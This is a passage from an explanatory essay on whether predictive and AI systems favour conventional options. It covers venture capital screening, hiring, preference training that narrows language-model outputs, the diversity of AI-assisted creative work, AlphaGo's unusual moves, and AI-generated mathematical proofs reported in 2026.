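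Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a screening system for job applicants on this principle and compared it with an ordinary predictive model. Both models updated their data with the outcomes of the applicants they selected, but when choosing whom to interview, the ordinary model gave no weight to what the company might learn from the interview. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) makes the same distinction more generally, finding that under selective labels, a system that learns to predict does worse than one that learns to decide.

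Exploration has also worked on a commercial short-video platform with billions of users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that, in experiments over three months, recommending videos the system was uncertain about made new and rarely watched videos easier to discover. This improved users' experience in the long term.

But a bad loan can cost thousands of dollars and harm the borrower, while a bad video wastes only a few seconds. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes that adding optimism to a lending model reduces wrongful refusals but increases loans to people who default. The investor in the example would also make as many as nine investments in novel types that have almost no chance of succeeding. Those investments make sense only if the results arrive in time to inform enough similar decisions.

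### Predicting the wrong kind of success

A system can also favour conventional options when it has plenty of data and its predictions are accurate. Suppose the investor compares two startups. The first has a 30% chance of returning three times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, so each dollar brings back $0.90 on average. The second has a 5% chance of returning fifty times the investment, or $2.50 per dollar on average. Software trained to predict whether a startup will succeed ranks the first one higher. Both of its predictions are correct, but the investor would lose money on average by following the ranking. More data would not change the ranking, because the first startup is more likely to succeed.

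This puts novel options at a disadvantage if their payoffs tend to be rarer and larger than those of conventional ones, as is probably the case in venture capital. *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, by Mazet Sonilhac, describes research that counts a startup as "good quality" if it survives and attracts further funding. Both modest companies and breakthroughs can meet that definition.

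Training the software to predict the financial return helps, but rare events are hard to learn from. If the investor's records contain 20 startups like the second one, there is a 36% chance that none of them paid off, in which case their average recorded return is zero. Bonelli (2023) argues in *Data-driven Investors* that data technologies give investors an advantage in forecasting outcomes that are common in past data.

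For some decisions, people disagree about what a model should predict. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article about selecting medical students, calls the lack of consensus about what makes a good doctor "the criterion problem". Exam results are easy to record, but a model that predicts them may reject applicants with other qualities that matter in practice. When every success is worth about the same, as with loans of equal size and interest, predicting success produces much the same ranking as predicting value.

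### Typical answers from language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in its training text. At this stage it is called a base model, and it gives common ideas a high probability and rare ones a low probability. If software draws answers at random in proportion to these probabilities, rare ideas appear roughly as often as they did in the text, but they may never appear if it always takes the most likely next word.

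Developers then post-train the model to make it useful. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference training, which rewards the kinds of answer that raters liked. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer as

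reward = true quality + *α* × log(base probability) + noise

where the base probability is how likely the base model was to give that answer, and *α* is the strength of the bias. Preference training seeks high rewards while keeping the model close to the base model, and *β* measures how strongly it does the second. The best solution then makes each answer's new probability proportional to

(base probability)^*γ* × exp(true quality/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

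Any bias towards typical text makes *γ* greater than 1, which exaggerates existing differences. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If *γ* is 3, the trained model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. When one answer is much better than the others, the quality term can outweigh this effect, so the argument applies mainly to questions with many good answers.

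To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. In four other datasets, the more typical answer was preferred in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, against 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those four.

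There is good evidence of a preference for typical answers, but it is less clear that this preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Most of the additional datasets had no separate correctness rating, so they can't be used to separate typicality from quality.

Preference training also does not explain most of the loss of variety. In a poem-writing test on the Tulu 3 family of models, Zhang and colleagues measured a diversity score of 45% for the base model, 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference training. About 70% of the drop therefore occurred during supervised fine-tuning, although the example answers used at that stage may themselves have been typical.

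Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that how varied a model's answers remain depends heavily on the examples used to train it. They tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. Fine-tuning on answers from just two other models left 38% of the base model's variety. Further fine-tuning on a broader collection raised this to 62%, but later training reduced it again. The two fully trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the original variety. Versions trained directly from the base model, with rewards for meeting checkable criteria, kept 93% on average.

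Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained small models on an artificial language, where the correct probabilities are known. Their outputs could end up too similar or too varied, depending on where the models started and how much data they received.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on short programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, both fully trained versions produced much less varied stories, but an AI judge preferred these to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This training helps a person who wants one good story, but may not help a publisher who wants a hundred different ones.

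### Writing typical text and favouring it

A bank or funding agency may use a language model to score proposals that people wrote. A model that writes predictable text may not favour such text when it ranks proposals. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small models, following each from the base model through post-training. After post-training, the models wrote more predictable stories. Surprise per word fragment, as measured by a model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower in one family and 24% to 25% lower in the other. But when the models chose the better of two stories, their choices barely shifted towards the more predictable one. The data rule out a shift of more than about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

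The test covers only short stories on ten prompts, and it measures how training changed the judges. A judge may have favoured predictable text before training, as one of the two base models did slightly. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did.

When asked which story was more creative, trained judge models no longer reliably chose a real story over the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. An organisation therefore can't assume that asking such a model to reward creativity will help novel proposals.

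Users can recover some of the variety in a model's writing by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well, or better. With GPT-4o, 100 answers to simple questions covered 93% of the valid possibilities without probabilities and 87% with them.

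Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot fully restore variety in its answers. The change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which made answers less accurate but no more varied. That result doesn't rule out gains in variety from asking the model for a list.

### When a low score is a mistake

Most novel options fail, so a system that ranks them low may be right. The investor's example deliberately used a type whose 15% success rate is better than its record suggests. The software has only the four failures to go on, and most types with that record may be bad. If novel types as a group have the success rates that the shrinkage formula assumes, those with four failures will succeed 6.7% of the time on average, which matches their score. If novel types succeed only 3% of the time, pulling their scores towards 8% overstates their chances.

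A preference for conventional options is therefore unjustified only if novel options do better than their scores imply. To check, an organisation can define novelty in advance, accept a random sample of novel options that it would normally reject, and compare the results with the scores. Suppose the investor backs 400 randomly chosen novel startups that the software gave a 6.7% chance of success and recommended rejecting. If the scores are accurate, about 27 should succeed, and the number will usually fall between 17 and 37. If 50 succeed, the scores are too low, and if 12 succeed, they are too high.

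The investor should run the same check on conventional startups with the same score, because the software may underrate both groups equally. The check should measure returns as well as success rates. If it measured only success rates, it would find no error in the score of 5% for the startup with a 5% chance of a fiftyfold return, yet the investor would be wrong to reject that startup.

Few organisations want to accept hundreds of options that they expect to fail. Li and colleagues instead studied a company that already assigned applicants at random to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Comparing the screeners' results shows how borderline applicants turn out, but reveals little about applicants whom even the most lenient screener would reject.

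The organisation may still have reason to explore after a passed test. Scores can be right on average even if a few of the rejected types are excellent, and finding those few may make up for the failures along the way.

### Searching and checking

The mechanisms above matter less when a system can test its solutions before anyone uses them. The system can generate many candidates and pass each to a verifier, a procedure that reliably determines whether a solution works. Computers can check formal mathematical proofs this way, including those that AI systems write. The verifier accepts any correct proof, however unusual, so the system does not need past examples to tell which proofs are correct.

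Checking can also make up for unreliable first answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of the Olmo 3 model on a set of school mathematics problems. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and one fully trained version 93% of the time. Given 16 attempts, every version solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. Someone who could recognise the correct answer would therefore do about equally well with any version.

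The system must still generate the novel solution. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a narrowed model keeps returning to the same paths across repeated samples, which makes rare but better answers harder to find. If a model produces the key idea once in 1,000 attempts, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding it. If post-training reduces that rate to once in 100,000, the chance falls to 1%, however good the verifier is. Rewarding checkable answers can cause some narrowing too. On the same school problems, the last stage of training for one Olmo 3 version removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's, as the model settled on the dominant correct method.

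No such verifier exists for a startup, a job applicant or a research proposal. The only real test is to fund the project or hire the person and wait, often for years.

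## Evidence from systems that select people, companies and projects

Much of the field evidence comes from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. Commercial databases record which startups each firm funded and what became of those startups, so researchers can compare a firm's choices before and after it began using software that learns from past investments.

### Startups that resemble earlier ones

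Bonelli studied what changed when venture capital firms adopted such software. In the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, he describes platforms that firms built for themselves, which track startups and score them by extrapolating from the records of earlier ones. Outsiders can't easily see when a firm starts using one. According to *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024), Bonelli inferred it from data-related jobs. Crumling dates adoption from a firm's first data-related hire.

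To measure novelty, Bonelli compared the text of each startup's business description with the descriptions of earlier venture-funded startups in the same industry. High "backward similarity" is meant to indicate a business that others have already tried. The measure can be wrong, because a company with a new kind of battery may describe itself in the same words as its predecessors, and an ordinary company may use fashionable new ones.

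Adopters shifted their investments towards startups with high backward similarity. Within that group, more of the startups they chose survived and raised further money. But they became less likely to fund startups that achieved a rare major success, such as a highly cited patent or an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. Bonelli reported this pattern in 2023 and again in the paper's February 2025 revision.

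Whether this exchange is bad for the investor depends on the size of the successes. Crumling puts the usual return on an IPO at 5 to 10 times the investment, and on an acquisition, where another company buys the startup, at 1 to 5 times. If an IPO returns 10 times the investment and an acquisition returns 2 times, a firm needs five extra acquisitions to make up for one missed IPO. The public may lose more than the investor, since much of the value of a breakthrough goes to people other than the investor.

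Firms that hire data scientists may already differ from other firms, for example by having decided to take fewer risks. To get around this, Bonelli used the introduction of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet. The service made software and web businesses cheaper to start, so investors in those industries had many more startups to assess and a stronger reason to automate the work. If the investors most exposed to this change also changed their choices the most, automation is a plausible cause.

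This method's weak point is that cheap computing also changed the startups. It let investors back more small experiments in software, and the share of those startups that reached an IPO might have fallen even if nobody had used scoring software. The results therefore depend on how well the comparison separates the effect of scoring software from this change in the startups, and Bonelli says only that they "suggest" causation.

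### New to the investor, familiar in the data

Crumling found what looks like the opposite. She followed 927 American venture capital firms from 2010 to 2022 and classed 59 of them as data-driven. After becoming data-driven, a firm made about 15% more investments a year outside the main hubs of San Francisco, San Jose, Boston and New York. In areas with 25 or fewer venture investments in the previous five years, the increase was about 60%. These increases amount to few deals, about half an extra investment a year per firm outside the hubs and 0.15 in the areas with little previous investment. Firms that had specialised in one industry also became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

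The adopters were growing, and growth alone might have led them to look for deals outside the hubs. Crumling therefore matched each adopter with a similar firm that hired a venture partner in the same year. Venture partners look for deals but don't make the final decision, so their role is fairly similar to the data scientists' role. The matched firms also made more investments, but the increase was in the hubs.

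She then tried to isolate the part of adoption that was unrelated to a firm's current plans. Firms that had backed AI startups before 2010 knew the technology early, and firms that had just raised a new fund could afford to hire. When she used the combination of the two to predict adoption, the results were in the same direction. But the estimates were much larger than the original ones, and Crumling says the model may have overfitted, since only 4% of the yearly records came from data-driven firms.

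A version she presented in December 2025 puts the increase at about 20%. That figure counts investments outside either a firm's usual locations or industry, according to her summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. The shift was stronger towards first-time entrepreneurs and founders who had not attended elite universities.

Most of this is compatible with Bonelli's result, because the two researchers measure different kinds of novelty. HEC Paris quotes Bonelli as comparing a startup with earlier venture-funded companies in its industry, whoever funded them. Crumling compares it with the places and industries in which one firm usually invests. Suppose a San Francisco firm funds a Nebraska company that sells booking software to dentists. Nobody at the firm knows the founder or the area, so by Crumling's measure the investment falls outside its network. But dozens of companies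 have sold booking software before, so by Bonelli's measure the startup is conventional. Having so many predecessors also makes it easy for software to score. A company two streets from the investor's office, with a product nobody has tried to sell before, would be novel by Bonelli's measure but within the firm's network by Crumling's.

Crumling's account of the earlier research overstates the disagreement. She describes Bonelli's investors as favouring startups similar to their own previous investments. The two findings would be hard to reconcile if Bonelli had measured that, but Bonelli's measure was different.

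Bonelli and Crumling still disagree about major successes. Bonelli found that adopters became less likely to fund both failures and major successes, while Crumling's 2024 version found more of both among adopters' startups outside the hubs. There, adoption raised the chance that a startup would reach an IPO or a private valuation above $1 billion by 2.6 percentage points, an increase of 26%, and by 4.5 points in the quietest areas. Overall, it made no clear difference to that chance. Adopters' startups outside the hubs were also less likely to raise further money than their startups in the hubs.

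Bonelli and Crumling count different outcomes, which may explain some of the difference between their findings. Bonelli includes highly cited patents, while Crumling includes billion-dollar valuations, which depend partly on how much investors are willing to pay that year. A finding of "no clear difference" from 59 adopters could also miss a moderate fall. A good test would sort a single set of investments by both measures and check whether the successes outside the hubs had many predecessors.

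The newer version's higher rate of major successes, which Crumling reports for ECGI, applies only to startups that survived their early funding rounds, so it may not hold across all startups funded. For example, 100 startups outside a firm's network might produce 40 survivors and 8 major successes, while 100 inside it produce 60 survivors and 9 major successes. The outside group would then have a higher success rate among survivors (20% against 15%) but a lower one per startup funded (8% against 9%). The 2024 figures avoid this problem because they cover all first investments from 2010 to 2018, including those that failed early.

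### Whether to blame the software or its users

Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, accepts that investors with AI tools tend to avoid breakthrough investments, but attributes this more to how they use the tools than to what the tools can do. He trained standard algorithms on past American funding rounds and tested them on rounds not used in training. His main sample has 34,902 rounds, about 7% of which involved a startup that later had an IPO. The best-known result comes from random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The startups it picked that reached an IPO had raised 55% more money than the successful picks of an "average investor", and its failed picks had raised about half as much as that investor's failures.

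The average investor in this comparison is hypothetical and picks startups at random, so their success rate is that of startups overall. A real venture capitalist may do better. The figures also count every IPO alike, whether the company did something new or copied a rival, so they don't show how well the algorithms found unusual companies.

Even so, Bissoto's result weakens any claim that software trained on past data must miss large successes. He trained algorithms to predict IPOs directly, and they could do so to some extent. They also improved the selection of startups that later raised far more money than they had before, his proxy for high returns. A firm that trains its software to predict survival or the next funding round has chosen an easier target, and may select more conventional startups as a result.

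Bissoto also looked at investments by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which released free machine-learning tools in 2015 and 2016. Before 2016, these companies took part in 1.2% of the funding rounds of startups that eventually had an IPO, and afterwards in about 6.25%. He takes this as a sign that investors with strong AI skills can find major successes. But the percentage could also have risen because the three companies made more investments. They also have advantages that an ordinary fund lacks, such as being able to become a startup's customer.

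Venture capitalists have their own preference for conventional founders. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used French administrative records to predict how young companies would perform, then compared the predictions with venture capitalists' choices. The investors backed some companies that predictably performed poorly and passed over others that predictably performed well. They favoured founders who were men, had attended elite schools and were based in Paris. Such founders succeeded more often, but investors gave these characteristics more weight than the difference in performance justified.

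A model trained on investors' past choices would copy their exaggerated preference for Parisian graduates, whereas one trained on companies' results could correct it. The second model could therefore select more unusual founders than its users would, but still select fewer unusual businesses. This fits Crumling's and Bonelli's findings reasonably well.

Recent interviews suggest that users do have some control. Between May and December 2025, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at firms that make substantial use of AI (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, 2026). People still made the final investment decisions, but most of the data-driven firms used a score threshold to decide which startups a person would look at. One firm's system reduced about 1,000 startups a week to a few dozen. Another firm estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams got a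 partner's direct attention.

Some firms set their systems to let through more weak startups so that they wouldn't miss atypical founders. Others relied more on performance measures, especially for older startups with longer records. The interviewees came from early adopters and their contacts, so these practices may be uncommon elsewhere, and interviews can't show whether the looser thresholds led to better investments. They do show a limit of human review, since a partner who reads only the top-scoring startups can reject a bad one but can't recover a good one that the system removed.

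### Choosing whom to interview

Employers face a similar problem when they screen résumés, but they get results much sooner than investors do. Li and colleagues used applications for professional jobs at a large American company to compare its recruiters with two models, the ordinary predictive one and their exploring one, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. They measured quality by how often the applicants selected for interview would be hired.

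Both models outperformed the recruiters on this measure. The ordinary model chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the exploring model chose more. In this case the company could interview a more diverse group without giving up quality.

The bonus shrinks as results come in, so it is not a fixed preference for any group. If the company kept hiring a smaller share of rarer kinds of applicants than of familiar kinds, the exploring model would go back to favouring the familiar kinds.

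The comparison used the company's past records, so it estimates what the models would have achieved. Hiring also depends on the judgement of interviewers, who may prefer conventional candidates. That preference would work against the exploring model, which makes its good result more persuasive, but the comparison does not show how well the people it chose would have done the job. Demographic diversity is only one kind of novelty, since an applicant from a group the company has rarely interviewed may have an entirely conventional career.

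### Drugs and research projects

In drug discovery, AI seems to have helped most with drugs of medium chemical novelty, meaning that their structure differed somewhat from that of existing drugs. Lou and Wu (2021), in *AI on Drugs*, used patents and job advertisements to measure pharmaceutical companies' AI capability, and compared this with the new drug candidates they took into preclinical research. Companies with more AI capability found more candidates, but the effect was weaker for close copies of existing drugs and for entirely novel molecules.

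A plausible explanation is that chemists need little help to vary a known molecule slightly, while models have few relevant examples to draw on for a completely new one. AI also helped more when scientists already understood how a drug acts on the disease, and less when no treatment existed. Much of the benefit came from employees who knew both AI and drug discovery. These results concern systems from before 2021, and newer ones may do better with unfamiliar molecules. The measure also covers only preclinical research, years before anyone knows whether a drug works in patients.

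Accurate data can narrow a search even when no model has distorted it. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Their paper, *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, sets out when people with correct information about one project do worse than people with none.

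An invented example shows how this can happen. Four research teams choose among five possible drug targets each year for three years. One target is worth 100 a year to any team that works on it, one is worth 60, and three are worth 10 each. The teams know these values but not which target has which, and they see one another's results.

With no further data, the teams lose nothing by trying four different targets in the first year, and they earn 38 each on average. They then know where the best target is, either because one of them found it or because only one target is untried. Each team earns 100 in each of the two remaining years, for an average total of 238.

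Suppose a published dataset shows which target is worth 60. A team that takes it every year earns 180. A team that tries an unknown target first earns 32.5 on average in the first year. It has a one in four chance of finding the best target and otherwise goes back to the known one, so its expected total is 172.5. Each team therefore does better by staying with the known target, so all four end up with 180 instead of 238, and nobody finds the target worth 100.

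The harm is greatest when the data identify a target good enough that people stop searching. If the dataset had instead identified one of the targets worth 10, the teams would have ruled it out and searched the others.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this idea in an online experiment in which people searched among projects of unknown value. Revealing that a project had middling value lowered participants' earnings and made groups less likely to find the best project. In genetics, they also found that scientists took longer to discover the more valuable targets when they had data on moderately promising ones. The genetic evidence is weaker than the experiment, because scientists may have had other reasons for their choice of targets. People made the choices in both settings, so a reviewer who sees the same data as the system may well be drawn to the same options.

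### What happened to the rejected options

The venture capital studies show that firms fund different startups after they adopt data tools, and that the new choices can be more conventional in one respect and less so in another. They provide much less evidence about the quality of the startups the firms turned down. Crumling had no records of the startups that firms considered, so she could only observe where they invested. An extra investment in Nebraska may mean that the software found a company the firm would have missed without it, or that it gave a higher score to one the partners already knew.

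Researchers can partly fill the gap when a startup that one investor rejected gets money from another. If the startup later goes public, the database records its success, and researchers can ask which investors missed it. But a startup that every investor rejects never enters a sample of funded companies such as Bissoto's. If those startups are mostly the strangest ones, the samples contain the least information about the kind of startup for which the software's judgement is most in doubt.

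The French records that Lyonnet and Stern used include companies without venture capital, so they show the performance of many companies that investors rejected. A rejected company's success is strong evidence that investors missed an opportunity, but its failure is weaker evidence that they were right, because their money and advice might have saved it. This limitation matters most for companies that need years of expensive research before they can sell anything, which are more likely to be doing something new.

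The gap could widen as more investors adopt these tools. Hellmann and colleagues expect firms' AI capabilities to converge because the firms draw largely on the same public information, but they doubt that investment strategies will converge too. If strategies did converge, a startup that one system scored too low would be less likely to get money from another investor, and researchers would see fewer of these mistakes.

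## Evidence from systems that generate ideas and solve problems

The systems in the venture capital and hiring studies chose among options that people had proposed. Language models and game-playing programs produce their own options, so they could add novel ones. Studies seem to disagree about whether they do, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Three measures of novelty

Suppose a publisher asks 100 writers for a short story set at sea. Without help, 40 write about shipwrecks and the other 60 each choose a different subject, most of which the publisher has seen before. With help from a language model, 90 write about a lighthouse keeper who collects lost sounds, a subject no earlier author has used. The typical story is now more novel, but the set is less varied because it covers at most 11 subjects instead of 61.

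How much new ground a whole field covers is a separate matter because it depends on what other people do next. Fiction about the sea narrows if writers spend the next ten years producing versions of the lighthouse story. It widens if one of the other ten stories starts a new genre, even though that story barely changed the average novelty or the variety of the original 100.

### Better stories that are more alike

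*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both individual stories and the stories as a set. Participants were randomly assigned to write a very short story alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. The final data contain 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories by 600 evaluators, who wrote no stories themselves.

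Access to one AI idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by about 5%, and access to five raised them by about 8%. Less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a separate word test, gained the most. But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike than those by people working alone.

Doshi and Hauser excluded writers in the unaided group who admitted using AI. Any who used it without admitting it would have reduced the measured differences between the groups, so the true differences may be larger. All the AI ideas came from a single model, which is now old. Writers who used several models might have produced more varied stories.

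### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that switching models may add little variety. The researchers collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that have many good answers, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They then gave 100 of these requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times per model, at settings that allow considerable randomness.

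The researchers compared the answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

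These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Two descriptions of a slim phone case, for example, will have a lot in common whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests. They acknowledge that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale.

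Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remained under a more demanding comparison. They also dispute the best-known example, in which 1,250 metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, comparing time to either a river or a weaver. The groups appeared on a chart that flattened the embeddings into two dimensions, which can merge separate groups. When they labelled what each metaphor compared time to, and tried several other ways of grouping the answers, they did not find the two groups.

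They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. Models do repeat themselves, as the identical mottos show, but nobody yet knows how much narrower their answers are than those of a comparable group of people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. This agrees with the gains from asking a model for several answers at once, and means some of the sameness comes from how people use the models.

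### More productive scientists, narrower science

The largest study of the range of topics a whole field covers is Hao and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI, so much of its evidence concerns tools older than today's language models.

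Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers as a group covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than papers written without AI. There was also 22% less engagement among later papers that built on the AI research. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a move towards areas with the most data, which resembles the streetlight effect in drug research.

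A scientist who gains so much has little reason to avoid a crowded topic, even if avoiding it would benefit science as a whole. But the career gains are only associated with using AI, and scientists who take it up may already have more money or ambition. The narrowing is also modest, and it describes the AI papers as a group. Those papers reduce the number of topics that science covers only if they replace work that scientists would otherwise have published on other topics, for instance by drawing away people and grants.

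*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Papers that used AI had more short-term and long-term citations and scored higher on two measures of novelty, one for new combinations of existing knowledge and one for new objects of study. Novelty and citations were especially high where researchers adapted AI to their field instead of using a ready-made tool.

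Both findings can be true, as with the lighthouse stories. Ten laboratories may each publish something unusual compared with earlier papers, while all ten work on the same newly released dataset. The 2026 study scores papers one at a time, so it doesn't contradict a narrowing of research overall. Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so the more original papers may have come from more original researchers.

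### Go after AlphaGo

A program can learn to play the board game Go from the results of games, without anyone judging its moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some of the experts watching, but it turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

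DeepMind reported that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from a part of the program trained to imitate strong human players. Another part, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. The program used both to search through possible continuations, and the search favoured the move even though a human was unlikely to play it. A program that only imitated human players would almost never have played it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and became stronger still.

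One famous move is weak evidence of how often such programs play unusual moves, or of whether people learn from them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the second question. It compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman Go program would have chosen.

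After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' moves improved, and the professionals played more moves that had not occurred in earlier games. These new moves also became more closely associated with good play. Simple copying doesn't fully explain this, because a move that everyone copies from a program is new only the first time. However, the study is a before-and-after comparison, and training methods may have changed in other ways over the same years. It also measures novelty against past games, so it doesn't show whether the professionals' games became more or less like one another.

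### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The first proof of a result must be new in some sense, but it may still consist of familiar techniques. Experts' comments on the methods are therefore better evidence of novelty than the difficulty of the problem.

One such problem was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with far fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, meaning a sum of terms that each multiply a few bits together. According to the conjecture, at least one bit noticeably influences this chance unless the chance is almost constant. If so, an ordinary computer can read an influential bit, work out the polynomial that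 remains, and repeat until the unread bits hardly matter. This takes more looks than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The run produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on its third day. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) names earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof builds on. It also quotes four researchers who had proved a special case in August and then studied the full proof. They found that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". They describe a proof that recombines known ideas and also develops them further.

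Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the AI's proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He accepts the proof because the proof-checking program Lean verified it and human experts have gone through it. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years. If so, the necessary ideas were probably within reach of existing mathematics.

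OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, also rests on earlier work. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined OpenAI's claim that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the proof passed their tests but did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. They don't rule on how original the method is, which is harder to judge without those credits because a reader who doesn't know the earlier work may mistake a borrowed idea for a new one.

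The best example of a new method is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximate answer than existing methods give is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Such proofs often depend on a code, a way of writing an answer with enough redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz reported that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones in the field.

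Her judgement is worth taking seriously because she knows the alternatives well. But she gave it in text messages on the evening of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs OpenAI published that day. She also found the paper very badly written, and still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. A closer reading could reveal a connection to known constructions that the paper does not explain.

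An AI proof can also contradict what specialists expect. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the fastest possible method grows roughly as *n*^*ω*, and mathematicians had sought the value of *ω* since the 1960s. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that *ω* was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that *ω* is exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, *n*² is 100 million and *n*^(9/4) is a billion.

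A system trained on text by people who expected the answer to be 2 still proved otherwise. Its conclusion was unconventional, whether or not its method was original.

These results are also a selected sample. OpenAI released 372 of them on one day in October without a list of failures, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often its system succeeds. Aaronson noticed that his own conjecture was missing from the release and assumed OpenAI had tried it. The problems that systems solve may be the ones where recombining known techniques is enough.

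It is too early to tell whether the proofs will broaden mathematics. A new code matters to the field if other people, or other AI systems, use it to prove further results. Aaronson says the stream of solutions tires him, and he wonders whether mathematicians will ever have time to digest them.

### Does a checkable goal explain the difference?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI may also be more novel on verifiable tasks, because a system trained to win at Go or satisfy a proof checker is rewarded for whatever works, while training on imitation and human ratings favours typical answers.

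The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues tested AI models on 50 unpublished, well-defined problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. When the team showed the model the official answers, it found errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Scoring the model only by agreement with the experts' original answers would therefore have understated its accuracy. Kagan-Kans adds that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with the most open questions in physics.

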